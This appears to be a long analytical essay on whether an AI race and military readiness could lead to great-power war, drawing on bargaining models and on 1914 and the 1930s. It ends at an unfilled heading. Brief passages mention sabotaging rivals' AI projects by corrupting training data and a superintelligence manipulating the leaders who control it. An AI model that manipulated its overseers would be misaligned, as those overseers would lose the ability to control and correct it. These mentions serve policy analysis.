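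A state could in principle tie its hands by making a promise it would be punished for breaking, but the penalty would have to exceed everything it might gain from overwhelming power. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little leverage left. Intentions can also change. In most signalling models, a state's character stays fixed, but a rival may reasonably expect leaders who gain enormous power to want to use it.

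The remaining options are more speculative. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, although they would have to be worth an enormous amount. It could also try to build AI that is incapable of helping to crush other countries, or that refuses to. The rival would then have to believe that the refusals will hold, that no secret system exists without them, and that the AI will not help design a successor that is less likely to refuse. Nobody currently knows how to guarantee any of this.

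Diplomatic statements require much less of a government, so they are weaker evidence of its intentions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites this as a sign that the two countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls it a pretty easy declaration to make. A government with hostile plans could have agreed to it without giving anything up. The statement might still help if the two sides mainly fear each other, because cheap talk helps in that situation in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

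The real case may be easier than the hardest one, because a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use it to destroy anyone. If the rival gives these three possibilities probabilities of 50%, 50% and 20%, each conditional on the ones before, it sees a 5% danger. A signal that halves only the last probability lowers the danger to 2.5%. Patell and Guest think that modest reassurance could be enough to keep a frightened government from going to war, and that it might only have to last until the rival catches up. As a precedent, they point out that at times during the Cold War the United States deliberately arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

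## How arms races, first-strike fears and shifts in power could lead to war

Reassuring a rival about one's intentions may not be enough to prevent war. In Slantchev's model, governments that had no uncertainty left about each other still went to war after arming. Arming can also lead to war in other ways that don't require either side to misread a signal.

### Arms races that settle and arms races that run away

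In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations that leave beliefs out altogether. Each state adds to its arms in proportion to what its rival has (reaction). It cuts back in proportion to what it has itself, because arms are a burden (fatigue). A constant, grievance, covers the hostility that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. If *x* and *y* are the two levels of arms, then

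rate of change of *x* = (reaction × *y*) − (fatigue × *x*) + grievance,

and the equation for *y* has the same form.

When fatigue exceeds reaction, arms for two identical rivals level off at grievance / (fatigue − reaction). If fatigue is 0.6 a year, reaction is 0.5 and grievance is 1, that level is 1/0.1, or 10. If reaction is 0.7 instead, it exceeds fatigue and arms grow without limit. An observer would have trouble telling the two races apart early on. Starting from zero, arms reach 1.8 after two years in the first race and 2.2 in the second. After thirty years, they reach 9.5 and 191.

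When the rivals differ, the race settles if the product of their fatigues is larger than the product of their reactions. Suppose both states have a fatigue of 0.6, but one has a reaction of 0.7 and the other has a reaction of 0.4. The race settles because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36 and 0.7 × 0.4 is 0.28. This supports the critics' case for restraint, since one state's weaker reaction is enough to stop the race. But that state ends up with an arms level of 12.5 while its rival has 16.25, and a government that expected a war might not accept that.

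AI could change these numbers by making countries richer. The critics in 2025 expected this to help America militarily, but arms spending would also put less strain on a richer rival. If fatigue fell from 0.6 to 0.45 while reaction stayed at 0.5, an arms race that would have levelled off would keep escalating, even if neither government had become more hostile.

Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think, and governments sometimes do stop to think. Arms races also don't always lead to war. The American and Soviet arsenals grew for decades without a war between the two countries, and the equations don't specify the level of arms at which fighting starts. To explain why a war would start, we need a reason why attacking would be better than living with a heavily armed rival.

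### When each side does better by striking first

War is destructive, so there should be some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that governments sometimes fail to reach one partly because they cannot trust each other to keep to it. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. People often cooperate because they expect to meet again, but this does not help the gunslingers, since whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate later.

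Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be what the war would cost each of them. A will keep the peace only if its share is worth at least *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B only if its share is worth at least (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>) − *c*<sub>B</sub>. If these two payoffs from striking first add up to more than 1, no division satisfies both. This happens when

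*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1, whoever strikes first wins all of it with probability 0.6, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. Striking first is then worth 0.45 to each side, so any division that gives both at least 0.45 will hold. If the first striker's chance of winning rises above 0.65, no division will hold, because the two sides would need more than 1 between them to prefer peace. At 0.75, for example, each side would need at least 0.6, for a total of 1.2.

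There is still always a deal that both states would prefer to war, because fighting is costly (Powell 2006). At 0.75, they could toss a coin for the prize and expect 0.5 each, whereas a war in which either is equally likely to strike first would give them an expected 0.35 each. But either state could expect 0.6 if it attacked before the toss.

Readiness for total war can make this better or worse, depending on which forces a country mobilises its whole economy to build. Spreading aircraft over more bases reduces what an enemy gains by attacking first, so it widens the range of bargains that will hold. That range narrows if the country builds forces that can do great damage but are easy to destroy on the ground.

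The formula also applies to the fear that superintelligence would make attacking less costly. Fearon distinguishes between technology that makes an attacker more likely to win and technology that only lowers the costs of attacking. Lower costs narrow the range of workable bargains and reduce the first-strike advantage needed to break the peace, but they do not create this problem on their own. If war costs each side 0.05 instead of 0.15, peace fails once the first striker's chance of winning exceeds 0.55. The scenario in which AI knocks out a country within moments easily meets this condition because it combines low costs with a huge advantage from surprise.

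Fearon considers a third possibility, that technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. This could make war rarer, because governments that care most about survival would find it too risky. He suspects that first-strike advantages have mattered in only a few wars, and that even in those, they did not make attacking the best response to every choice the other side could make.

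### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state can also have a reason to attack when surprise offers no advantage. Suppose two states dispute a territory over two periods, and holding it is worth 1 per period. If they fought today, one state would win with probability 0.9 and would lose 0.1 from fighting whether or not it won. The winner would keep the territory for both periods, so fighting now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to that state.

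If the strong state waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole territory for the first period, worth 1. The strong state's payoff in the second period depends on how far power shifts, because nothing will bind the rival once it has grown stronger. If the strong state's chance of winning falls to 0.3, it can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting in the second period. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and it does better by attacking now. If its chance falls only to 0.85, waiting is worth 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and it keeps the peace.

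This assumes that the declining state ends up with no more than it could get by fighting. Powell's calculation is more favorable to that state, because it lets the rising state offer everything except what it could win by force. On his calculation, waiting is worth 1.4 in the first case and 1.95 in the second, which leads to the same decisions. His general condition for war is that power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what there is to divide minus the total the two states could secure by fighting. In the example there is 2 to divide. Fighting now would give the strong state 1.7 and the weak one 0.1, so the surplus is 0.2. If the strong state's chance falls to 0.3, the weak state's payoff from fighting rises from 0.1 to 0.6, a shift of 0.5, which is more than the surplus.

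Neither state in this example is greedy or mistaken. The rising state might sincerely promise to be generous, but both sides know that it could change its mind once it is stronger. Pre-emptive war involves the same problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), following Powell, explain that when surprise gives an advantage, a state that holds back lets its opponent strike first, which is equivalent to a large and very rapid shift in power.

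Because the condition depends on how much power shifts per period, a slow change can be harmless even if it eventually becomes very large. The rising state can keep the peace by making small concessions over time. Economic growth usually shifts power over decades, but an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the design of their successors, might shift it within months. The condition also depends on the shift a government expects, so a government might attack because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

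### Speed and uncertainty

On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down about 9% and most of the way back up within an hour. In a "flash war", a term used by writers on autonomous weapons, automated forces would similarly respond to each other before anyone could decide whether to continue. Richardson's arms races unfold slowly because governments set budgets once a year. If automated forces responded every two seconds, and each response were 10% larger than the last, the responses would be 17 times as large after a minute. A stock exchange can suspend trading and cancel some trades afterwards, but no one has similar authority over two great powers.

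Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that shorter decision times will lead states to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep to assurances like the one Biden and Xi gave in 2024, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An enemy might also deceive the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that faster decisions leave less time for a hotline call. They also warn that swarms of small AI-steered drones could do a great deal of damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim felt it had to threaten something drastic to stop them. The papers share two authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

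In his chapter of the RAND volume on the AGI race, Karl Mueller says there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If he is right, automated skirmishes would usually stop when a leader saw the damage and decided against a war. However, in the wars he has in mind, people had to carry out each step, and some had time to refuse, so the historical record is weaker evidence about forces that could do most of the damage in the first few minutes.

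Uncertainty about who would win can also lead to war. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 1. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining its plan would have taught them how to resist. In the earlier arithmetic, this kind of disagreement can lead to war even if striking first brings no advantage. If each side thinks its chance of winning is 0.7 and expects a cost of 0.15, each wants at least 0.55, and the two demands cannot both be met.

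AI seems likely to produce more disagreements of this kind. It is hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues note that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A state could also enter a war without knowing that enemy hackers were already inside its systems. Fearon, in a chapter for RAND, draws a more hopeful conclusion from this. He expects governments to be less confident about starting complicated operations if every commander has to suspect that the networks will fail at the worst moment. This would help if both sides had about equal doubts. But if one state could find all the intruders in its own systems and still disable its enemy's, conventional attack could become much easier for a while.

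Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, thinks this uncertainty is the main danger and that faster progress toward AGI would end it sooner. She expects AGI to help forecast how a blockade or sanctions would play out and how an adversary would interpret a military move. If rival governments used simulations with similar assumptions and formats, their expectations might converge, and misreadings would cause fewer crises. She assumes rival governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the scale of training, without seeing the models. She acknowledges that a state might gain by hiding its progress while others revealed theirs.

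This argument has two difficulties. First, Japan's case suggests that governments most want to hide the information most relevant to who would win, and a simulation cannot account for information that nobody puts into it. The second difficulty comes from Powell's condition. Faster progress shortens the uncertain period, but it also increases how far power can shift within a month or a year, and a large, visible shift gives the side that is behind a reason to attack. Kreps's proposal would therefore work best if two countries advanced quickly at about the same rate, but perfect transparency could make war more likely if one were clearly pulling ahead.

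Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short whatever governments do. He thinks the speed itself is the problem, because competitors save time by neglecting safety and security.

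### Attack and defence as both sides invest

Whether AI favours attack or defence may depend on how much both sides invest. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, the attacker often gains at first and the defender gains later. In a land war, for example, a small attacking force can find gaps in a thinly held front. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front, further increases on both sides help the defender more.

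The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *d*, independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × *d* × (1 − *d*) on average. That is 9 flaws when *d* is 0.1. If better AI raises *d* for both sides, the number rises to 25 at 0.5, then falls to 9 at 0.9 and about 1 at 0.99. Better AI therefore helps attackers at first, but helps defenders once it can find nearly all the flaws.

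This makes the middle of the process the worst time for a crisis. The danger also depends on whether the two sides improve together. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender finds 50%, the attacker can use 45 of every 100 flaws, more than it could at any skill level if the two were evenly matched. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect the defender until it installs the repair, so a power company that takes a year to fix a known flaw stays vulnerable to it for that year.

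Fearon guesses in the RAND volume that AGI would favour the defence in conventional war once more than one state had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make this more dangerous. If he is right, a large stock of AI-guided weapons might make conquest harder for everyone, as the advocates of readiness hope. The exception he makes is for the first state to get AGI, which might seize some territory before its opponent adapts. One of his examples is China disabling American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

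### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

A first strike between nuclear powers makes sense only if the victim cannot retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might prevent retaliation. Better sensors and analysis could make the ocean "transparent", revealing where missile submarines are. AI might also locate mobile launchers on land, or make missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. They call the result a "strategic monopoly", and distinguish it from a lesser dominance that would let a state subdue its rivals in other ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a nuclear power would move toward hair-trigger alert even if it only had the impression that an enemy could find its weapons.

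Fearon doubts that AGI would make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker has to destroy every submarine, launcher and bomber at about the same time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 20 submarines and launchers. If the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all 20 would be about 36%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance against each one, and would have to be sure of that figure without a real test.

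The obvious way around this is to attack something all the weapons share, such as the communications that carry their orders. Fearon responds that a worried state can isolate these systems more rigorously from outside networks and give its crews printed tables of random codes. Disabling communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

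Fearon expects threatened states to find other countermeasures, such as using decoys or moving missile submarines into lakes, where enemy submarine-hunters cannot follow. Against a perfect missile shield, they could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defences. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon concludes that a state could become far richer through AGI and still be unable to conquer a nuclear power.

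This is a good argument against expecting an easy victory, but it is less reassuring about the risk of war because some of the countermeasures are themselves alarming. If governments hid nuclear devices in each other's cities, they might preserve deterrence, but there would be many more ways for a device to go missing. Fearon recognises that trying to restore a secure deterrent could itself be dangerous. He also thinks the more likely risk is mutual fear in an intense crisis, and a small improvement in first-strike capability can add to this fear.

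Suppose a leader expects their country to lose 100 units of what it values if the enemy strikes first, 60 if their own country strikes first, and nothing if there is no war. Striking first then reduces the expected loss only if the leader thinks the enemy is more than 60% likely to attack. If the leader believes, rightly or wrongly, that AI would cut the loss after a first strike from 60 to 30, that threshold falls to 30%. Retaliation is still certain and terrible in both cases. But the leader is now more willing to attack, and because the enemy knows this, it thinks an attack is more likely.

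Superintelligence may be too strange for either side to judge what it could do. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who compare its powers to those people have attributed to gods, and add that humans trying to work out whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon thinks that if we assume it could have any power consistent with physics, we can no longer discuss policy sensibly. The only rational course would then be to destroy all such research at once, including one's own, because no government could be trusted with the result. He therefore looks for limits on what it could do. Even a superintelligence could not predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private, and somebody would still have to build the weapons it designed. These limits protect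 a deterrent well against an AI that is merely much better at analysis, but less well against one that could manipulate the people in charge. Fearon admits he does not know what could be done about such manipulation.

### Attacking an AI project before it succeeds

If a rival's AI project might shift power drastically, a state could attack only that project rather than the whole country. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing implies this danger. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, which gives a rival every reason to stop the project before it is finished. Racing avoids the danger only if the rival does not realise what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win. A project of the necessary size probably could not be kept secret,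 and the last condition implies a close race, while supporters of racing want a "healthy lead".

People have considered preventive attacks before, but no state has carried one out against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb with which to retaliate. A government considering an attack on American or Chinese data centres today would have to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation.

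Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the research, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. Mueller suggests that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive early research, copy or steal the results, and try to apply them faster. In the preventive-war model, theft reduces the shift in power. A rival that can steal the leader's AI, and so expects its chance of winning to fall only from 0.9 to 0.85, has little reason to fight. Poor security at AI companies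 may therefore slightly reduce the risk of war, although it also helps criminals and careless governments get dangerous systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to argue that racing is a mistake. In the usual table, a country gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither country does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so it should race whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff when both race to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a strict sense. With their numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

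Restraint can last only if countries prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think they should, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it too, and a controlled one could let a few people seize power there. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the structure of the Stag Hunt that Jervis borrowed from Rousseau. If mutual restraint were worth 4, racing alone 3, both racing 1 and restraint alone 0, a country should hold back as long as it thought its rival less than 50% likely to race. Inspections that exposed cheating could then make a real difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour cooperation, partly because it could make mutual restraint more valuable.

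Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to wreck any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with espionage and go on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or quietly degrading a training run. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and then use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

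The proposal's supporters think this deterrence already exists, because data centres are so easy to attack. Burying one underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally, and spies or hackers could still get in. But the supporters also think states should maintain this deterrence by explaining in advance what they would do at each stage, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing enough inspection to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers once agreed to limit missile defences.

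In the preventive-war model, sabotage is attractive if it is cheap and reliable, because it stops power from shifting without a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it will stay cheap and reliable. Algorithms keep improving, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites, so destroying a few large data centres would slow AI development without stopping it. AI may also help companies secure their networks. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on missiles. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence in a certain building might then attack the building and start a nuclear crisis. They therefore consider MAIM worth studying but probably temporary. Its main benefit would be to give people more time to make AI safe.

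Secrecy can also conflict with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor sabotage that resembles an ordinary technical failure, since it is less likely to provoke retaliation. But engineers who think their training run failed by chance will restart it, and their government will not have learned that anyone was willing to stop it. Mueller points out that such attacks are hard to deter because nobody knows whom to punish, and that a cheap attack may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. We should therefore expect frequent minor sabotage under this system. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer line because governments can tell whether someone has used a nuclear weapon, while nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable.

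### More than two powers

Most of these models include only two states. With *n* powers that can threaten one another, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might go to war, so five powers make ten pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 0.5% chance of war in any year. If the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.995<sup>10</sup>, or about 4.9%, in a year and about 39% over a decade.

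The pairs are not independent, because allies join each other's wars and a shock such as a sudden advance in AI could frighten every government at once. If each pair's risk stays at 0.5%, these links make wars larger but less frequent, so the yearly chance of at least one war is below 4.9%. In the extreme case, in which all ten pairs fight or none do, the chance is only 0.5%, but any war would involve all five powers. The 4.9% figure may therefore overstate how often war would happen, and it does not measure how bad a war would be.

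More rivals may also raise the risk for each pair. In Richardson's model, if every state reacts to all the others, each state's total reaction grows with the number of rivals. With a reaction of 0.2 to each rival and a fatigue of 0.6, an arms race among three states is stable, because 2 × 0.2 is less than 0.6, but a race among five grows without limit, because 4 × 0.2 is more than 0.6. Real states do not react to their friends this way, so two firm alliances would behave more like two states. But a government that wants to be able to fight two rivals at once needs larger forces than either has, and each rival may think those forces are meant for it.

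Having several rivals changes sabotage even more, because under MAIM any one of them can decide that a project is intolerable and attack it. If each of four rivals were 30% likely to attack, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack would be 76%. This makes the threat of sabotage more convincing, but it also lets the most nervous government decide for everybody whether to attack. A victim with four possible attackers may also blame the wrong one.

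Third parties can also prevent wars. If a state that strikes first has a 0.75 probability of winning a prize worth 1 and loses 0.15 in the fighting, attacking is worth 0.6 to it. If it also expects to lose another 0.2 because a third power will take advantage of its exhaustion, attacking is worth only 0.4, and an equal division of the prize, which gives it 0.5, holds again. A nuclear power that used most of its missiles to disarm one enemy would have few left to deter the others. Neutral countries can also carry messages or apply pressure, as Karlin believes China and India did with Russia in October 2022. Third parties restrain an attacker only while they are strong enough to matter. A government that expected superintelligence to make it stronger than all its rivals combined would have less reason to worry about them, but they would have more reason to act together before that happened.

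## Whether past preparation for all-out war brought war about

In *What can international relations theory learn*, Lebow (2014) calls the First World War a foundational case for theories of deterrence and rational decision-making, and thinks recent historical work causes problems for all these theories. He finds that leaders exaggerated how constrained they were and how free everyone else was. A government that thinks this way will see its own mobilisation as forced and its rival's as a choice.

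### Offensive plans and the July crisis

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that an exaggerated belief in the power of attack was a principal cause of the First World War. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed to prove that faster guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders when everyone fires once a minute, and 10,000 more when everyone fires ten times a minute. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and only the attackers have to cross open ground.

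Van Evera thinks the belief in easy conquest did harm by making expansion look both possible and necessary, making small shifts in strength alarming, and encouraging brinkmanship and secrecy. It also gave states a reason to mobilise first. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet that once German preparations began, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. On 30 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, urged Austria to mobilise because every hour of delay made things worse. Some governments began mobilising in secret, which suggests they thought they could gain a useful head start.

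Van Evera argues that a state's incentive to move first depends on how well it can hide its preparations, how much a head start changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would let it take or hold. If any of these is negligible, the incentive is too. He admits that the evidence about motives in July 1914 is patchy and that he has to infer some motives from circumstances.

Jack Snyder, who studied the same war plans in the 1980s, emphasised the armies' own interests. An offensive plan gives a general staff more prestige and more control over how a war unfolds than a plan to wait for the enemy. If he is right, offensive preparations may reflect the interests of the officers who drew them up more than the government's aims, and a rival could easily misread them.

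In *The New History of World War I*, Lieber (2007) rejects most of this. He argues that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and provoked the war knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He denies that they misjudged modern weapons, lost control of events, or attacked because they feared their enemies would move first. Snyder replied, and the two continued the argument in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008).

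Lieber is right that some German leaders expected a long war. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Moltke and two of the country's leading military theorists did, while the War Ministry and Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, expected a short one. But they all agreed that Germany needed a powerful offensive. One explanation, from The National Interest's *The Great War*, is that professional soldiers understood defensive firepower, but almost none of them thought that anyone could win a long war. An army that expects to lose a long war has a strong reason to stake everything on the first few weeks, even if it understands how deadly machine guns are. So Lieber's evidence does more to weaken the idea that the generals were deluded than the idea that their plans were dangerous.

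Moltke's preparations for a long war made the start of the war more dangerous. Schlieffen had planned to invade France through Belgium and the Netherlands, but Moltke left the Netherlands out because Germany would need a neutral neighbour to trade through if Britain imposed a blockade. This squeezed his armies into a narrower corridor, so they had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège almost immediately. Other countries could mobilise and then wait, but German mobilisation meant invading Belgium, which left diplomats very little time. In 1913 Moltke also dropped the plan for a campaign mainly against Russia, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France.

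In other respects Germany prepared badly for a total war. Moltke wanted to stockpile supplies for the long term, but the War Ministry blocked him. The army and navy had no joint plan, and economic planning was poor. Germany did enlarge its army, partly because Erich Ludendorff, who later popularised the term "total war", encouraged Moltke from late 1912 to demand many more troops. The outbreak of war in 1914 is therefore much better evidence about the danger of offensive plans with tight schedules than about the danger of the stockpiles, spare factories and dispersed bases that Karlin and other advocates of readiness recommend.

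### Did anyone want to fight before it was too late?

Germany's fear of Russia fits the preventive-war model closely. From about 1910 German intelligence reported that Russia could mobilise faster than before, and the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Germany would have little hope of winning. In December 1912 Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". The arms race on land mattered because it gave Germany a reason to fight before 1917.

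Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, debate whether other governments thought the same way. Marc Trachtenberg finds similar reasoning in Paris. On 6 August 1914, days into the war, President Raymond Poincaré feared that Germany would accept an American offer to mediate, which would have left Germany as powerful as ever and France exposed to new threats. Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker reply that the resemblance is superficial. They say France and Russia mobilised because they expected war within days, while Germany acted on fears about later years.

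Schuker adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. In Powell's model, the expected shift in power could be reason enough to attack even without such intelligence. Jervis, who introduces the debate, thinks that German fears of a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable, though better policies might have dealt with them.

Trachtenberg also doubts that mobilisation timetables swept governments into a war they were trying to avoid. He notes that these governments paid remarkably little attention to what a settlement might look like. He adds that the danger of war pushes states to compromise, so a government that waits until the last moment to bargain is not necessarily committed to fighting. Showalter (2006), in *The Great War and Its Historiography*, reports that few historians still believe in "war by accident" and that most give Germany the largest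 share of the blame. This supports Mueller's view that wars do not start by accident. But Showalter also describes governments that watched and copied one another's forces after 1905 and did not believe they could withstand a first strike, so they saw less point in conciliation. Leaders still chose whether to fight, but the preparations made war look like a better choice than it otherwise would have.

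### Battleships that made an enemy of Britain

The naval race tests the critics' second claim more directly, because Britain had to decide what Germany's new battleships were for. In 1898 and 1900 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz obtained laws for a large battle fleet. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) gives the planned ratio as two German capital ships to every three British ones. The fleet had to be strong enough to do so much damage in a battle that Britain would lose its command of the sea even if Britain won. Tirpitz expected Britain to accept Germany's ambitions rather than risk this.

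Germany's naval buildup helped push Britain into agreements with other powers. A treaty with Japan in 1902 let the Royal Navy concentrate on Germany, and agreements with France and Russia followed in 1904 and 1907. Britain had other reasons too, since its empire was expensive to defend and the South African War had been a strain. Still, the British had good reason to suspect Germany's motives for building the fleet. Britain needed a strong navy to be safe because it was an island that imported much of its food, whereas Germany already had one of the strongest armies in Europe. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, called the German fleet a luxury. In terms of Bayes' rule, he was arguing that a peaceful Germany would have been unlikely to build it.

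The naval race's role in causing the war is less clear. By 1912 Germany was turning back to its army, and Britain was still ahead at sea. The crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans. In a 1913 German war game, the German fleet attacked the Royal Navy in British waters and was destroyed, and when war came the real fleet stayed mostly on the defensive. But Tirpitz's programme had taken money from the army and turned a probable two-front war into a three-front one. A build-up can therefore make a war larger and harder to win without starting it.

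### Whether earlier rearmament would have stopped Hitler

Advocates of readiness can cite the 1930s in reply to the example of 1914, since the democracies were slow to arm and war came anyway. From 1919 British governments planned their forces on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. They abandoned this assumption in 1932 but did not rearm seriously until the middle of the decade. Meanwhile German military spending rose from around 1% of national income when Hitler took power in 1933 to nearly 20% in 1938.

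The case that earlier preparation would have worked depends partly on how Hitler's generals would have responded. In 1938 Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, opposed an attack on Czechoslovakia because he expected Britain and France to intervene and Germany to lose. He resigned that August. If Britain and France had been better armed and more willing to fight, Beck might have persuaded more of his colleagues, though we cannot know whether they would have restrained or removed Hitler.

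France, however, was preparing for total war, and this was one reason it did not stop Hitler earlier. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region that treaties had barred to German forces. The French army was still much stronger than the German one, but its leaders told the government that they could not act without a large mobilisation. They had designed the army around mobilising the whole nation for a long war and had no force ready for a small operation. France did nothing, because its only alternative was something close to full-scale war. This supports the critics' first claim, that a state should prepare for the conflicts it is most likely to face.

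Late rearmament by Britain and France may also have given Hitler a reason to hurry. In November 1937 he told his senior commanders that Germany had to seize the territory it wanted by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries were rearming and its advantage would then disappear. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues that this pressure was acute by 1939, and that Hitler preferred to fight while he still had a lead because Germany could not keep up with its rivals' combined production. Britain and France started late and then rearmed quickly, which gave Hitler a temporary advantage and made it obvious that it would not last. If they had rearmed as fast as Germany from 1933, he might never have had that advantage.

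Britain might also have bought the wrong equipment if it had rearmed earlier. Its two best fighters of 1940, the Hurricane and the Spitfire, first flew in November 1935 and March 1936, and British scientists first demonstrated the principle behind the country's radar defences in 1935. A large air force ordered in 1933 would have consisted mostly of biplanes. The government could have paid for factories and a trained workforce first and ordered the aircraft later. This would have given Britain something like the wide manufacturing base that both sides of today's debate want.

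By the spring of 1939 Britain was rearming quickly, had promised to defend Poland and had introduced conscription. Hitler invaded Poland anyway, hoping that his pact with Stalin would keep Britain and France out. Britain's readiness in 1939 did not deter him, though something else might have. He resembles the committed aggressor in Baliga and Sjöström's model, who arms no matter what his rival does. British restraint could not have persuaded such a leader to disarm, and British weapons did not create his wish for conquest. The 1930s are therefore strong evidence against relying on restraint alone, but they do not show how to treat a rival who is mainly afraid.

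### The war scare of 1983

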